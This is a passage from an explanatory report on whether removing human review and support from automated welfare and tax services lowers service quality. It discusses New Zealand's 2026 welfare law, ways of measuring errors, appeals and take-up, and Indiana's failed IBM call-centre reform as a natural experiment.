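# Whether removing human review from AI-assisted public services degrades service quality

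## What is removed when a public service drops its human review

Automated decision-making in public services uses software to decide, or to help officials decide, who receives a benefit, how many hours of care a disabled person gets, or which applicant an office deals with first. Welfare agencies use it because they handle very large numbers of similar cases. In many services, officials still help people with forms, check results before letters go out and correct any that look wrong. Some governments are now removing these officials. Whether the service gets worse depends a good deal on which of their tasks are no longer done.

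### One claim, from form to appeal

In an invented case, Ana, who is 54 and has a lung disease, applies for a disability allowance. The online form asks for her "ongoing expenses", and she does not know whether the electricity for her oxygen machine counts. A helpline clerk could tell her. The office then wants a medical certificate within twenty working days, but her doctor has no appointment until the week after that. Someone at the office could note the reason and extend the deadline. Next, software compares her file with the rules and with tax records, finds wages, and produces a refusal, although the wages stopped in March. An official who opened the file before the refusal took effect might notice this and, if authorised, enter a different result. The refusal letter cites a clause and an income figure, and a person on the phone could explain where the figure came from. If Ana then appeals,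 a committee looks at the case again.

The people who answer Ana's questions and extend her deadline provide human support: they help someone apply, renew, correct a mistake or understand a decision. An agency can withdraw this support and still leave the decisions to officials. Indiana withdrew much of it when it automated its welfare offices. Human review is an official's check of an individual case before the decision takes effect. Without it, Ana's refusal goes out as soon as the software produces it. Override is the power to replace the system's result with another. An agency can keep review but abolish override, so that an official who reads the file and sees that the wage figures are out of date still has to let the refusal stand. Assessors who work with Australia's aged care algorithm are in roughly that position.

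A public service can have staff available to talk to people but give them little power to override its automated system, as a case from New Zealand illustrates. CCS Disability Action's *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* (2026) describes a man who spent about a year trying to stop automated notices about job opportunities to his wife, who has dementia. He could reach staff, and they agreed with him that the system was automated and hard to interrupt. This is a single anecdote from an advocacy organisation.

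### Why an appeal is no substitute

An appeal is a review that starts only after the decision and only if the affected person asks for it. It cannot replace help with the form, because someone who gave up on the application has no decision to appeal. It also cannot replace a check before the decision, because Ana goes without the money while the committee waits for papers. It helps only people who recognise the mistake and have the energy to contest it. If an outdated record causes errors in ten thousand files, an official who notices the pattern early can stop the processing, but if appeals are the only review, each of the ten thousand people has to write in.

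An appeal also provides no override unless the appeal body may depart from the system's result. If the computer's score legally determines the entitlement, a committee can only confirm that the software followed its rules. Courts may not help much either. According to Legal Futures' *Automated decision-making among new Law Commission projects*, the Law Commission for England and Wales, which advises on law reform, considers judicial review (in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully) "not well-suited" to scrutinising automated decisions.

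### Three kinds of software

The mistakes a reviewer can catch depend partly on the software. A rule-based system applies rules or scores that people wrote, such as a rule to refuse anyone whose income exceeds the limit. Its mistakes come from the rules or the data and recur in every similar case, so an official who knows the rules can usually trace them.

Other systems use a model that has learned patterns from past cases and estimates, for example, the chance that a claim is fraudulent. Because nobody wrote the rule, an official may struggle to explain why Ana's file scored high. If the agency used to investigate some groups more than others, the model may reproduce that imbalance. A language model is an AI system trained on text that answers questions or drafts and assesses documents. It could answer Ana's question about the oxygen machine at midnight, but it could also give her a fluent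 wrong answer and give the next caller a different one.

New Zealand's Law Commission, which is reviewing automated decisions by government, includes agentic AI in its definition of automated decision-making. These systems plan and carry out a series of actions towards a goal with limited human supervision. The definition also covers software that only recommends an option, supplies a score or sorts the queue. This breadth is sensible because an official may sign every decision and still have little influence if software determined which files the official saw and in what order.

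### What counts as quality

Service quality has several parts. Decisions should be correct, avoiding both payments to people who do not qualify and wrongful denials (refusing, cutting or reclaiming a benefit or service to which the person was entitled). People should be able to get through the process. This access is usually measured by take-up, the share of entitled people who receive the benefit or service. Decisions should be prompt, because a late payment can cause someone to miss rent. People should be given reasons that they can understand and, if necessary, dispute. The service should also treat groups fairly, so that errors and delays do not fall mainly on disabled people or on one ethnic group.

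Measures of service quality can move in opposite directions. Suppose a benefits office closes every file that lacks a certificate on day 21. Average processing time falls, and the office probably makes fewer wrong payments. But Ana, who is entitled to the benefit but hasn't supplied the certificate, gets a procedural denial, which is a refusal for a missing document, form or interview, whether or not the person qualifies. If officials may waive the deadline freely, more people like Ana get their money, but processing slows and results start to vary between offices. An agency can therefore be right that its service has improved while its clients are right that it has got worse.

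### The arguments for and against removal

The argument for removing officials starts with volume. New Zealand's Winter Energy Payment, a heating supplement, went to over 900,000 people in 2022. The Ministry of Social Development's *Regulatory Impact Statement Automated decision making in the welfare system* (2025) estimated that granting it by hand would take about 600 full-time staff every day for eight weeks. That is somewhat under forty grants per worker per day, a believable pace for clerical work. Recipients would probably gain little from having an official confirm that winter had begun. Automation gets the money to them sooner and spares them an interview. The ministry cites research in which young Māori mothers reported stress and stigma when they applied face to face.

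Software also treats similar cases the same way. An official who can bend a rule for a deserving applicant can also bend it for a cousin or against someone he dislikes, and removing his discretion takes away the opportunity for such abuse. Software can also compare claims with other records and catch false ones that a tired clerk would miss, although a trick that gets past it once may work many times. These benefits matter more in offices that had more favouritism and fraud to begin with.

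The ministry also argues that staff who no longer process routine files can spend the time with people who need them, a point opponents tend to pass over. Whether this happens depends largely on whether the freed hours stay in the service. *Maxim Institute report should be wake up call for Govt*, from the Public Service Association, a trade union with an obvious interest in the matter, links the welfare law to plans to cut 8,700 public service jobs. If the agency uses the freed hours to cut spending, Ana loses the official who would have checked her file, and the helpline gets no extra staff to help her.

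Much of the argument against removal appears in the ministry's own paper, where officials concede that automated decisions happen at scale and rely on data that may be inaccurate, and that some disabled people may find it difficult to answer a review in time. CCS Disability Action adds that many conditions fluctuate and do not fit fixed criteria. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, a former UNESCO official and a former Slovenian minister, argue in an opinion article that a caseworker's mistake hurts one person, while a system's mistake can hurt thousands before anyone notices, and that the burden of proof then falls on the citizen. Correcting a rule also repairs thousands of cases at once, provided that someone is checking for errors.

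*Algorithmic Government* (Henderson and Scrimgeour, 2026), a paper from the conservative Maxim Institute, takes an intermediate position. It favours automation for document handling and triage, but proposes that officials making important choices record their own judgement before they see the AI's recommendation.

### New Zealand's welfare law of 2026

New Zealand has just made this choice for its whole benefit system. Parliament passed the Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Act under urgency, without a select committee stage or public submissions. The bill had its third reading on 29 May 2026, according to the minister's statement in the National Party's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026). The New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026) records royal assent on 4 June.

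1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026) calls the technology AI in its headline, but the ministry told reporters that it would not use generative AI, the kind behind ChatGPT. *Modernising our processes*, a summary from the benefit service Work and Income, describes rule-based decisions that need no discretion. The legal power is wider than that description. As introduced, New Zealand Legislation's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* lets the ministry approve a system to "make any decision" under the legislation it administers, and removes the earlier list of permitted subjects. The ministry's Automated Decision-Making Standard, set out on 7 May in the New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026), covers discretionary decisions and patterns from machine learning as well as fixed rules. The ministry could apparently move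 to a machine-learning model later without returning to Parliament.

The Bill also requires the ministry to address "human oversight" in that Standard. The section under that heading covers only what happens after a decision. It provides a channel for challenging the decision, with human decision-makers who can correct it and look beyond the automated step, but does not cover an official's review of the file before payments stop. Under other sections, the ministry must bring back "substantial human involvement" if it cannot sufficiently reduce bias. If monitoring finds other faults, it must either correct them or bring back that involvement.

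The Ministry of Social Development's disclosure statement for the *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026) sets out how work is divided in the regular reviews of whether people still qualify.

| What the person does | What follows | Does an official look first? |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms that nothing has changed | Software continues the payment | No |
| Reports a change | A staff member reassesses eligibility and rate | Yes |
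| In certain cases, declares no change for three years, or declares no income while receiving only certain supplements | Staff consider whether to ask for more information | Yes |
| Does not reply in time | Software suspends the payment | No |

A New Zealand Gazette notice of 1 July 2026 applies automatic suspension to the Orphan's Benefit and the Unsupported Child's Benefit, which go to people raising children whose parents cannot. Officials still check some payments before they continue, but no official has to check a suspension made because a carer did not reply. If neither replies, the software cannot distinguish a carer who is in hospital from one who no longer qualifies. The ministry must normally give twenty working days' notice, and people can answer online, by phone or by post, so human support still exists, at least formally.

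CCS Disability Action sees the law as a savings measure that will push towards refusals. The ministry expects a wider package to save a net $158 million over five years, but attributes only about $20.5 million to this Bill. All of that comes from a new rule that drops a child from a caregiver's benefit at 18 unless the caregiver confirms that the child is still dependent and in education. Some of the savings will come from payments that should have stopped, but some may come from entitled families who missed a letter, so the amount alone doesn't show whether the criticism is right.

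The Ministry of Social Development already used automation for some discretionary decisions before the Act. Most of the provisions that officials added in 2026 "largely codify operational practice", according to its *Addendum to Regulatory Impact Statement Automated decision making in the welfare system*. The Privacy Commissioner's office nevertheless remained concerned about such a general power. The Law Commission plans to report on a legal framework by mid-2028, two years after the power took effect.

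### "Meaningful human involvement" in European and British law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that rest solely on automated processing. A decision escapes that restriction only if a person is meaningfully involved, which regulators' guidance explains as oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the result. Amsterdam's Court of Appeal found no such involvement when Uber dismissed drivers, because the drivers could not appeal and the employees responsible did not necessarily know enough to shape the outcome, as Computer Weekly's *Everything, everywhere, all at once* recounts. The European Commission proposed rewording the article in November 2025. Britain inherited the original article and loosened it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which treats a decision as solely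 automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it. The Act keeps the strict limit, with exceptions, for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, so Ana's claim would fall under it. For other decisions, organisations may automate if they provide safeguards, a change that Maclean, Crawford and colleagues described in *Data (Use and Access) Bill* while the Bill was before Parliament. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected at the time that ministers would be able to redefine central concepts by regulation. Organisations can also easily meet the test of meaningful involvement in form only. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions says that an agent reviews each case after its medical matching tool suggests a profile, but acknowledges in its own risk assessment that the agent may simply accept the suggestion. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency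 to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

### The UAE's plan for agentic government

The United Arab Emirates plans to go much further than New Zealand, with newer technology. In April 2026 it announced that it would move half of government sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making". In the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the prime minister described models that run a series of actions "without human intervention". He also said the government would assess ministers and directors general partly on how fast they adopt the new standards. The plan does include a phased roll-out, continuous assessment of performance and impact, and training for all federal employees.

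The announcement does not list the services concerned, set a maximum error rate or explain how a person would contest a result. The 50% target covers both agents that renew licences and agents that stop pensions, which are very different tasks. The prime minister reviewed progress on 12 May, according to the Dubai Protocol Department's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026). In August officials launched the next phase under the principle "human leads, AI enables", if Noqta's *UAE Starts the Clock on Agentic Government* (2026), apparently a company blog, is accurate. That principle could mean that an official checks each case, or that an official sets the goals and reads a monthly report.

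## How a decline in service quality is measured

The United Arab Emirates' plan does not set a maximum error rate. To set one, officials would have to know how often the current service gets decisions wrong, and few agencies do. They usually have figures they collect for other purposes instead, such as days taken, calls answered and appeals received. Any of these can hold steady or improve while the service gets worse for some of its users, and this is especially likely when an agency withdraws the staff who used to help them.

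### Audits of random samples

The most direct method is to have someone carefully decide a random sample of cases again and count the differences. A random sample includes people who never complained. The United States does this for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households buy food. State officials re-examine about 50,000 household files a year, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) rechecks about half of those, according to Fox 5 New York's *USDA*.

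The national SNAP payment error rate was 10.93% in fiscal year 2024 (USDA, 2025) and 10.62% in 2025 (USDA, 2026). It combines the money that states overpaid with the money that they should have paid but didn't, which were 9.26% and 1.67% in 2024 (Fox 5 Atlanta, *SNAP*). The rate does not measure fraud (USDA, 2025). It is also a share of dollars, so it doesn't show how many households got the wrong amount, as leppekja's personal dashboard, *Do states accurately determine eligibility and benefits?*, points out. A state that overpays every household slightly and a state that gives a tenth of its money to households that qualify for nothing can both have a 10% error rate.

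A more serious limitation is that the audits cover only households that receive benefits. If an office wrongly refuses Ana, the applicant in the earlier example, her file isn't in the sample. A state that starts demanding an extra payslip can therefore lower its error rate while turning away entitled people who can't find one. Payments Dive reported that all but 10 states had error rates above the 6% threshold in 2025, which could make them liable for part of the cost of benefits. States therefore have a much stronger reason to prevent overpayments than to avoid turning away entitled people.

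USDA publishes a separate error rate for denials of food assistance. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) cites it to report that state agencies decided nearly half of denials in 2023 improperly or without adequate notice. The figure includes people who did not qualify but whose letter failed to explain why, so it is not a rate of wrongful denial. It is still alarming, and it comes from a programme whose rules require civil servants to decide eligibility. Evaluators comparing an automated service with the human one it replaced should therefore not assume that the human service was good.

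### Procedural denials and take-up

An audit's result also depends on what the auditor counts as correct. Ana qualified but was refused over a missing certificate. An auditor who checks only whether the office followed its rules would count that refusal as correct, while one who checks whether she qualified would count it as an error.

It therefore helps to count procedural denials separately. A jump soon after an agency withdraws human support is a useful early warning, because much of the staff's work was chasing documents and extending deadlines. But the count includes both people like Ana and people who stopped replying because they had found a job. An agency can partly separate the two groups by checking how many people reapply and are approved on the same facts within, say, three months, because most of them were probably entitled all along. This check misses people who give up for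 good, and it fails if the office records unfinished applications as "withdrawn" instead of refused.

Take-up is the share of entitled people who receive a benefit, so it accounts for those who gave up, including those who never started a form. Nobody has a list of entitled people who do not claim, so analysts estimate their number from surveys. If 70,000 people receive an allowance and an estimated 100,000 are entitled, take-up is 70%. If the true number is 90,000, it is 78%. A fall of three points after a change in staffing may therefore be survey error. The number of recipients is easier to get, but it cannot replace take-up because it also falls when people's incomes rise. Some recipients do not qualify, so a successful drive against false claims will lower measured take-up without hurting anyone who was entitled.

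### Processing time

The average waiting time can fall while some people wait much longer. Suppose every case takes 20 days, and new software then finishes four-fifths of them in 2 days but leaves the rest for a smaller team of officials, who take 60. The average drops to 13.6 days, but one applicant in five waits three times as long as before. Roney Lima do Nascimento, a mathematics educator, warns of this in a GovInsider opinion article, *The human-review queue is the next digital divide*. He expects the slow queue to fill with people who have variable incomes, mixed paperwork or complicated households. He suggests agencies publish the 90th percentile (the time within which they finish nine cases in ten), the age of the oldest open case, and whether a person's benefit stops during the wait.

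He gives no data on how often this happens, but figures from the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), roughly fit the pattern. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Objectives Report to Congress* (2026), from an office inside the IRS that represents taxpayers, describes a filing season that went well for most people. The IRS processed nearly 139 million returns, most of them by software alone and without trouble. It also suspended more than 14 million returns during processing, and about 1.1 million people got their refunds later than normal, after an average of about five and a half weeks. These people were a little over 1% of the 90 million who received refunds, too few to shift an average by much. Victims of identity theft waited about 20 months for the IRS to resolve their cases.

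Averages of completed cases are also flawed because they leave out every case still open. An office that clears its two-year-old files will report a much longer average time that month, even though clearing them was valuable work.

### Calls answered

For over two decades the IRS judged its phone service by its "level of service", a figure that is supposed to show how often callers who want to speak to an employee reach one. But the IRS calculates it only for its Accounts Management lines, which numbered 33 in 2024. CPA Practice Advisor's *Taxpayer Advocate Tells Congress About IRS Hits and Misses This Tax Season* reports that the agency also leaves out calls it routes to automated answers and callers who hang up before they enter a queue.

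Figures for two filing seasons show that these exclusions matter a great deal. The 2024 figures come from *Telephone Level of Service and Average Wait Times* (2025), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA).

| Filing season | What the IRS or its critics counted | Share answered by staff | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Level of service, main lines | 88% | 3 minutes |
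| 2024 | Level of service, all 60 staffed lines | 63% | 8 minutes |
| 2026 | Level of service, main lines | 73% | 8 minutes |
| 2026 | All calls to the main lines | 59% | 8 minutes |
| 2026 | All calls to the other lines | 34% | 27 minutes |

The headline figure covers the phone lines that worked best and leaves out the others, which took 43% of all calls in 2026. Across all lines, staff answered about 48% of calls. The omitted lines serve some of the callers in most trouble, including people who can't pay what they owe, 31% of whom got through, and people whose refunds the IRS has frozen on suspicion of identity theft, 19% of whom did.

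The level of service also varies by season, because the IRS moves staff to the phones from January to April. Over the whole of fiscal year 2024 it was 65% on the main lines, with a low of 48% in June. Waiting times are flawed too, because the clock restarts at every transfer. Someone who waits ten minutes, reaches the wrong desk and waits ten more counts as two ten-minute waits, and TIGTA found that staff transferred about a third of calls at least once without resolving them. TIGTA asked the IRS to publish broader figures for the whole year. The IRS refused, replying that the level of service does not show what callers experience, although the agency's head had been quoting that figure to the Senate, and that waiting times for more than a hundred lines would confuse the public.

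The IRS started the 2026 season with 27% fewer employees than a year earlier, but that does not explain the whole decline in phone service, some of which was deliberate. Erin Collins, who heads the Taxpayer Advocate Service, had recommended moving staff from the phones to letters and unresolved accounts. In years when the IRS aimed for very high levels of service, phone staff spent up to 34% of their time waiting for a call. In the 2023 season they were idle for nearly 1.3 million hours, enough by her estimate to close more than 1.5 million additional cases. Worse phone service may therefore have allowed quicker replies to letters, so judging the IRS on only one of the two would be misleading.

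Comparing IRS phone service over time is about to get harder. In January 2026 the IRS announced that it would replace the level of service with the average speed of answer, the share of callers who hang up, and the time spent on the line. Johnson and Holtzblatt, in *Will New IRS Performance Metrics Measure Up?*, ask how the agency will count people who hear an automated answer first and then try to reach a person. They also want it to recalculate past years using the new measures. Otherwise, outsiders won't be able to tell how changes in staffing and technology affected service, because the agency will have changed its measures at about the same time. Similar caution applies to the Social Security Administration's phone statistics. None of these figures shows whether the caller got the right answer. The IRS used to check that on a sample of calls, and its chief executive had not said whether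 it would continue.

### Complaints, appeals and the reversal rate

Complaints, like appeals, come only from people who notice a mistake and have the energy to pursue it. Between January and May 2024, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) received nearly 250 complaints about IRS phone staff, some of whom had allegedly cut callers off. Its evaluators then placed test calls and found the service generally courteous (TIGTA, *Limited Testing Shows Taxpayers Generally Received Courteous and Professional IRS Telephone Service*, 2025). The complaints and the test results can both be accurate, because IRS staff answered more than 30 million calls that fiscal year and a limited test could easily miss a few hundred bad ones.

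Complaints are better for identifying what kinds of problems occur than for estimating how often they occur, but someone has to read them together to identify those problems. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines an algorithm used by a municipality that did not track error metrics. Complaints to the municipality may have gone to caseworkers one at a time, in which case nobody would have noticed that they shared a cause.

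Appeals look more promising as a measure, because the appeal body decides whether the first decision was right. The reversal rate is the share of appealed decisions that the appeal body changes. A high rate does not prove that the system is full of errors, nor a low one that it is sound, though critics tend to cite the first as proof and agencies the second.

Let *e* be the share of denials that are wrong. Wrongly denied people appeal at a rate *w*, and rightly denied people at a rate *r*. If the appeal body always decides correctly, the first group wins and the second loses, so

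reversal rate = *ew* / (*ew* + (1 − *e*)*r*).

Two invented services, each with 10,000 denials, show what can happen.

| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of denials that are wrong (*e*) | 5% | 20% |
| Wrong denials | 500 | 2,000 |
| Share of the wrongly denied who appeal (*w*) | 20% | 5% |
| Successful appeals | 100 | 100 |
| Share of the rightly denied who appeal (*r*) | 1% | 1% |
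| Unsuccessful appeals | 95 | 80 |
| Reversal rate | 51% | 56% |
| Wrongly denied people who never appeal | 400 | 1,900 |

Service B makes four times as many mistakes, but it receives slightly fewer appeals, the same number succeed, and its reversal rate is only about five percentage points higher. Almost all of the additional mistakes affect people who never appealed, so the appeal body has no files on them.

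The example is invented, but removing human support could well turn service A into service B. If the helpline clerk used to tell people when a refusal looked wrong and how to contest it, removing the clerk will lower *w* just as unchecked errors raise *e*. The appeal figures from either service, taken alone, are compatible with almost any error rate. The 100 successful appeals prove that at least 1% of denials were wrong, but if every unappealed denial was also wrong, the figure would be about 99%.

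Real appeal bodies also make mistakes. A committee that must follow the software's score will confirm wrong results, which lowers the reversal rate. A committee that accepts new evidence may reverse a refusal that was reasonable given the documents the office had, which raises the rate.

### When people file with AI

Counts of complaints and appeals have become harder to interpret because AI has made both much easier to write. A rise may mean that more people have a grievance or that more of the people with a grievance now write in.

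Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, looked for public services that may already be experiencing "agentic flooding", which they define as a surge in the number or complexity of requests that is caused by AI use and strains the service. Ordinary chatbots count as agents under their definition. They scanned 13 areas of government in 12 countries, using a language model to find candidates and people to check them. To include a case, they required a plausible way in which AI makes filing easier, evidence that demand had changed, and a public statement by officials or another credible source that AI was involved. Of 2,288 candidates, 84 cases in 11 countries met all three tests. Officials blamed AI in 58 of them. Requests had grown more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50, with 42 showing both. In 87% of cases, a language model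 had made it easy to write legally sophisticated text, and users generally did the rest by hand.

Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, attributed most of a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to AI-generated claims. Some letters were more than 4,000 pages long. People now contest financially important refusals more often, but there is no evidence that they are more likely to win.

Schmitz and colleagues say that their method supports no causal or quantitative claims. Some of the increases began before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. The 84 cases do not measure how common the problem is, because a case was included only if someone had publicly blamed AI. Officials can recognise a chatbot's prose in a long letter but not in a form with tick boxes, so the study probably undercounts cases involving AI. It may also overcount them, because an agency whose own errors had led to more appeals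 would have a motive to blame chatbots, and much of the evidence consists of officials attributing the increases to AI.

*The New Pro Se* (2026) examines the text of complaints filed by people who represent themselves in US federal civil courts. Among free-form complaints, the median density of legal citations was 51% higher in those the study flagged as AI-written than in all those from before AI. Complaints on standard forms did not show this difference. Officials can therefore no longer take a well-cited letter as a sign that its writer had a lawyer or a strong case.

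Complaints may also rise because more people with justified grievances report them, which makes the count more accurate. In Australia, the platform Hear Me Out uses a language model to match people's grievances with the right complaint body, and 20,874 people visited it between March and September 2026, according to *The Moving Frontier* (2026). That figure counts visits, not complaints, but some visitors probably had a justified grievance that they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

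Chatbots can also change the reversal rate. If they persuaded three times as many rightly denied people to appeal in service A, *r* would rise from 1% to 3% and the reversal rate would fall from 51% to 26%. The agency could then announce that its accuracy had improved, although no decision had changed. Governments can also reduce the number of complaints. In 14 of the 84 cases they responded with friction, a category that includes fees and limits on access, and a fall in complaints after such a step is weak evidence about quality. Anyone interpreting the count of review requests in Australian aged care has to account for these effects.

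### Few governments measure the effects of their AI

Most governments do not make up for these unreliable routine figures with studies of their own. OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports a survey of 36 member countries, 35 of which use AI somewhere in government. Only 10 reported any study of the impact, financial or otherwise, of any AI use. Eleven audit systems after deployment, and eight have a channel for citizens' feedback or complaints. Yet half said they decide whether to adopt AI based on evidence of potential efficiency or savings.

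Governments reported on themselves, and the United States and Germany did not take part. The answers cover 2023 and 2024, so the position may have improved since. But the test was easy to pass, because a single study was enough, and it could be a forecast made before the system went live. The OECD's examples, from Australia and Britain, evaluated government trials of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, not whether claimants got the right decision.

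### Evaluation as part of due process

Ho and colleagues argue that American agencies that adopt AI without evaluating it are probably violating due process, and probably also the rule against arbitrary agency action and the law on government purchasing. The Constitution forbids the government to take away certain benefits without due process. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court held that how much process a person is owed depends on what they stand to lose, on the risk that the existing procedure will take it from them by mistake and how far further safeguards would reduce that risk, and on the cost to the government. The second factor is essentially an error rate, so an agency that has never measured its errors cannot say how large the risk is, or whether software makes it larger or smaller than officials do. Lawsuits are a poor substitute for measurement because they depend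 on a few plaintiffs, while a system decides thousands of cases.

To show that evaluation is practical, the article cites the IRS, which assessed its phone help for decades as machines took over part of the work, and reports its own simple audit of the chatbots that states offer to benefit claimants. But the number the IRS publicised most was the flattering one. A legal duty to evaluate would achieve little if the agency could choose which calls or which claimants to count.

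Evaluation can't replace a hearing. If Ana learns that the system is right 97% of the time, she still doesn't know why it refused her and still needs a way to contest the result. But evaluation covers people who never ask for a hearing, and it applies the same test to officials as to software. Judging by the food-assistance figures, some states would be uncomfortable with their officials' results.

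### What a sound comparison needs

Suppose Ana's agency wants to know what will happen if it stops checking refusals before sending them. It first needs a baseline, measured in a fairly normal period while the checks are still in place. A baseline from the pandemic would make almost any system introduced in 2022 look good, because some American states received up to 33 times their usual number of unemployment claims, and for much of 2020 over a third of applicants waited more than a month.

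The agency also needs a comparison group. It could end the checks in half of its offices, chosen at random, and keep them in the rest for a year. If chatbots are driving up appeals, or a recession is bringing in more complicated claims, both halves will be affected, so the difference between them will mostly reflect the checks. If an agency ends the checks in every office at once, researchers have to compare it with a similar region that kept them, which is a weaker test.

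In both halves, experienced officials should then decide a random sample of cases again without seeing the first result. The sample must include refusals, closures and abandoned applications as well as payments, and the auditors should check both whether the person was entitled and whether the office followed its rules. A sample of 1,000 refusals from each half would be ample to tell service A from service B, because it would measure an error rate of 5% to within about 1.5 percentage points either way.

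The hardest part is finding out about the people who never appealed. Ana's file may show only that a certificate is missing, so the auditors cannot tell from it whether she was entitled. Someone has to phone or visit her and help her get the certificate. The helpline clerk used to do this work, and an agency that has let its clerks go will have to hire people to do it.

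## Natural experiments in which staff help was withdrawn

Between October 2007 and May 2008, the US state of Indiana replaced the personal caseworkers in 59 of its 92 counties with call centres and an online application. Officials planned to do the same in the other 33 but stopped because the new system performed so badly. Those 33 counties kept their caseworkers, so they can serve as a comparison group, which most reorganised services lack. Economists call this a natural experiment because events produced the two groups without random assignment. Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, compared the groups using records on nearly 3 million benefit recipients.

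### Indiana's contract with IBM

Governor Mitch Daniels announced the change in 2006, complaining of errors, fraud and very poor service. State officials also worried that close relationships between caseworkers and clients made fraud more likely. One caseworker had conspired with members of an Indianapolis church to take $62,000 in benefits. But the old system's error rates for food assistance in fiscal year 2007 were only slightly above the national average, and were below those of neighbouring Ohio and Michigan.

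In December 2006 the state gave IBM a ten-year contract worth $1.3 billion to process applications and renewals for SNAP, the food assistance programme; Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), which pays cash to poor families with children; and Medicaid, which covers medical costs for people on low incomes. About 1,500 of the 2,200 employees of the state's social services agency moved to IBM's call centres. The state still made the final decision on who was eligible.

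Before the change, each caseworker had a list of families, met them in person and guided them through the whole application. Afterwards, software put separate tasks into a queue for staff, and clients spoke to a different operator every time they called. No single employee was responsible for noticing that a family had sent the wrong form and would soon lose its benefits.

IBM's system reached 12 fairly rural Indiana counties in October 2007, 27 more in March 2008 and another 20 in May. Indiana could have learned from Texas, which had hired Accenture in 2005 to computerise eligibility decisions for children's health insurance. Texas cancelled that contract in 2007, after an initial rollout in just two counties had wrongly ended thousands of cases.

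### How people lost their benefits

The call centres soon had more calls than they could handle and left tens of thousands unanswered. Many operators had too little training in the new system, yet they were often the only people a client could reach. One woman missed a telephone interview because she was in hospital with terminal cancer. The system cut off her benefits even though she had called to explain. A deaf applicant waited a long time for her benefits because IBM required an interview by telephone.

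Paperwork probably did as much damage. IBM wanted every record in electronic form, so clients had to resend documents that their county office already held on paper. The backlog of unprocessed documents grew from about 11,000 in December 2007 to nearly 283,000 by early 2009. A single missing document was enough for a denial, so a family could be refused because nobody had opened the payslip it had mailed.

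Staff often assumed that a mistake on a form was the client's fault and treated it as a refusal to cooperate. The letters that followed did not specify the mistake, so clients could not easily correct it. Employees who had fallen far behind sometimes recommended a denial early, because that made their work look timely. The applicant then had to reapply or appeal, and either could take months.

Wu and Meyer take these details from court records and Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, and these sources are not neutral. The state and IBM sued each other over the contract, and the stories of the two women come from the state's complaint, which the state wrote to blame the company. The general picture of lost papers and unanswered phones is well supported, but nobody knows how many people lost benefits because of each fault.

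The state's final say on eligibility evidently did not prevent these losses. One likely reason is that an official who finds no payslip in a file has grounds to refuse, and cannot tell that the payslip is in a backlog elsewhere. A caseworker who had met the family could have asked them. State officials may also have approved IBM's recommendations in bulk, since Wu and Meyer do not measure how closely they checked them.

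Indiana is a clear case of premature withdrawal, which means removing staff or checks before anyone has shown that the replacement can do their work. The backlog was already in the thousands when the system covered only 12 counties, and the state extended it to 47 more within five months. Officials halted the expansion in January 2009, agreed on a plan of corrections with IBM in July and ended the contract in December. Local offices then resumed determining eligibility, and clients could again meet a caseworker in person.

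### Comparing the two groups of counties

Comparing the number of recipients before and after the change would be misleading, because the recession that began in late 2007 was pushing more people onto food assistance everywhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that enrolment rises from 10,000 to 10,200 in the counties that switched and from 10,000 to 12,000 in the other counties over the same months. Without the change, the first group would probably have reached 12,000 too, so its enrolment is 15% short.

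This method is called difference-in-differences, because it takes the change in one group and subtracts the change in the other. Wu and Meyer estimate it with an equation of this form, for each county in each month:

log(enrolment) = county + month + *β* × switched + population + error

The county term accounts for permanent differences between counties, such as one always being poorer than another. The month term accounts for anything that affected the whole state, including the recession. "Switched" is 1 once a county has IBM's system and 0 otherwise, and the population term adjusts for changes in the number and make-up of residents. *β* is the effect of the switch after these adjustments.

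The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that enrolment in both groups would have changed at the same rate if IBM had never come. The groups can start at different levels, as they did in Indiana. The counties that switched were more rural and poorer, with a median household income of about $45,000, against $55,000 in the comparison group. The assumption can't be tested directly, because nobody can observe those counties without IBM. But food assistance in the two groups had moved closely together for 18 years before the change, through recessions and booms.

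Wu and Meyer left out Marion and Lake counties, which contain Indianapolis and part of the Chicago area, because both were too large and urban to resemble any county that switched. The two counties had kept their caseworkers and together held 32% of the state's food assistance cases. Leaving them out makes the comparison fairer, but the study therefore provides little evidence of how the system would have worked in a big city.

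Other explanations fit the evidence poorly. Unemployment and employment followed similar paths in both groups, so the recession does not seem to have affected one group more than the other. Severe floods struck 26 counties in September 2008, but leaving those counties out barely changes the results. Adding bordering counties in neighbouring states to the comparison group also makes little difference.

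A further check compares all of Indiana with a weighted average of other states, mainly Ohio, Utah, Wisconsin and Kentucky, whose food assistance had previously followed the same path. At the worst point, Indiana was about 10% below that average. A 15% loss in counties with about half of the caseload should lower the state total by only about 7%, so either the remaining counties also had a small loss or the average is an imprecise match for Indiana.

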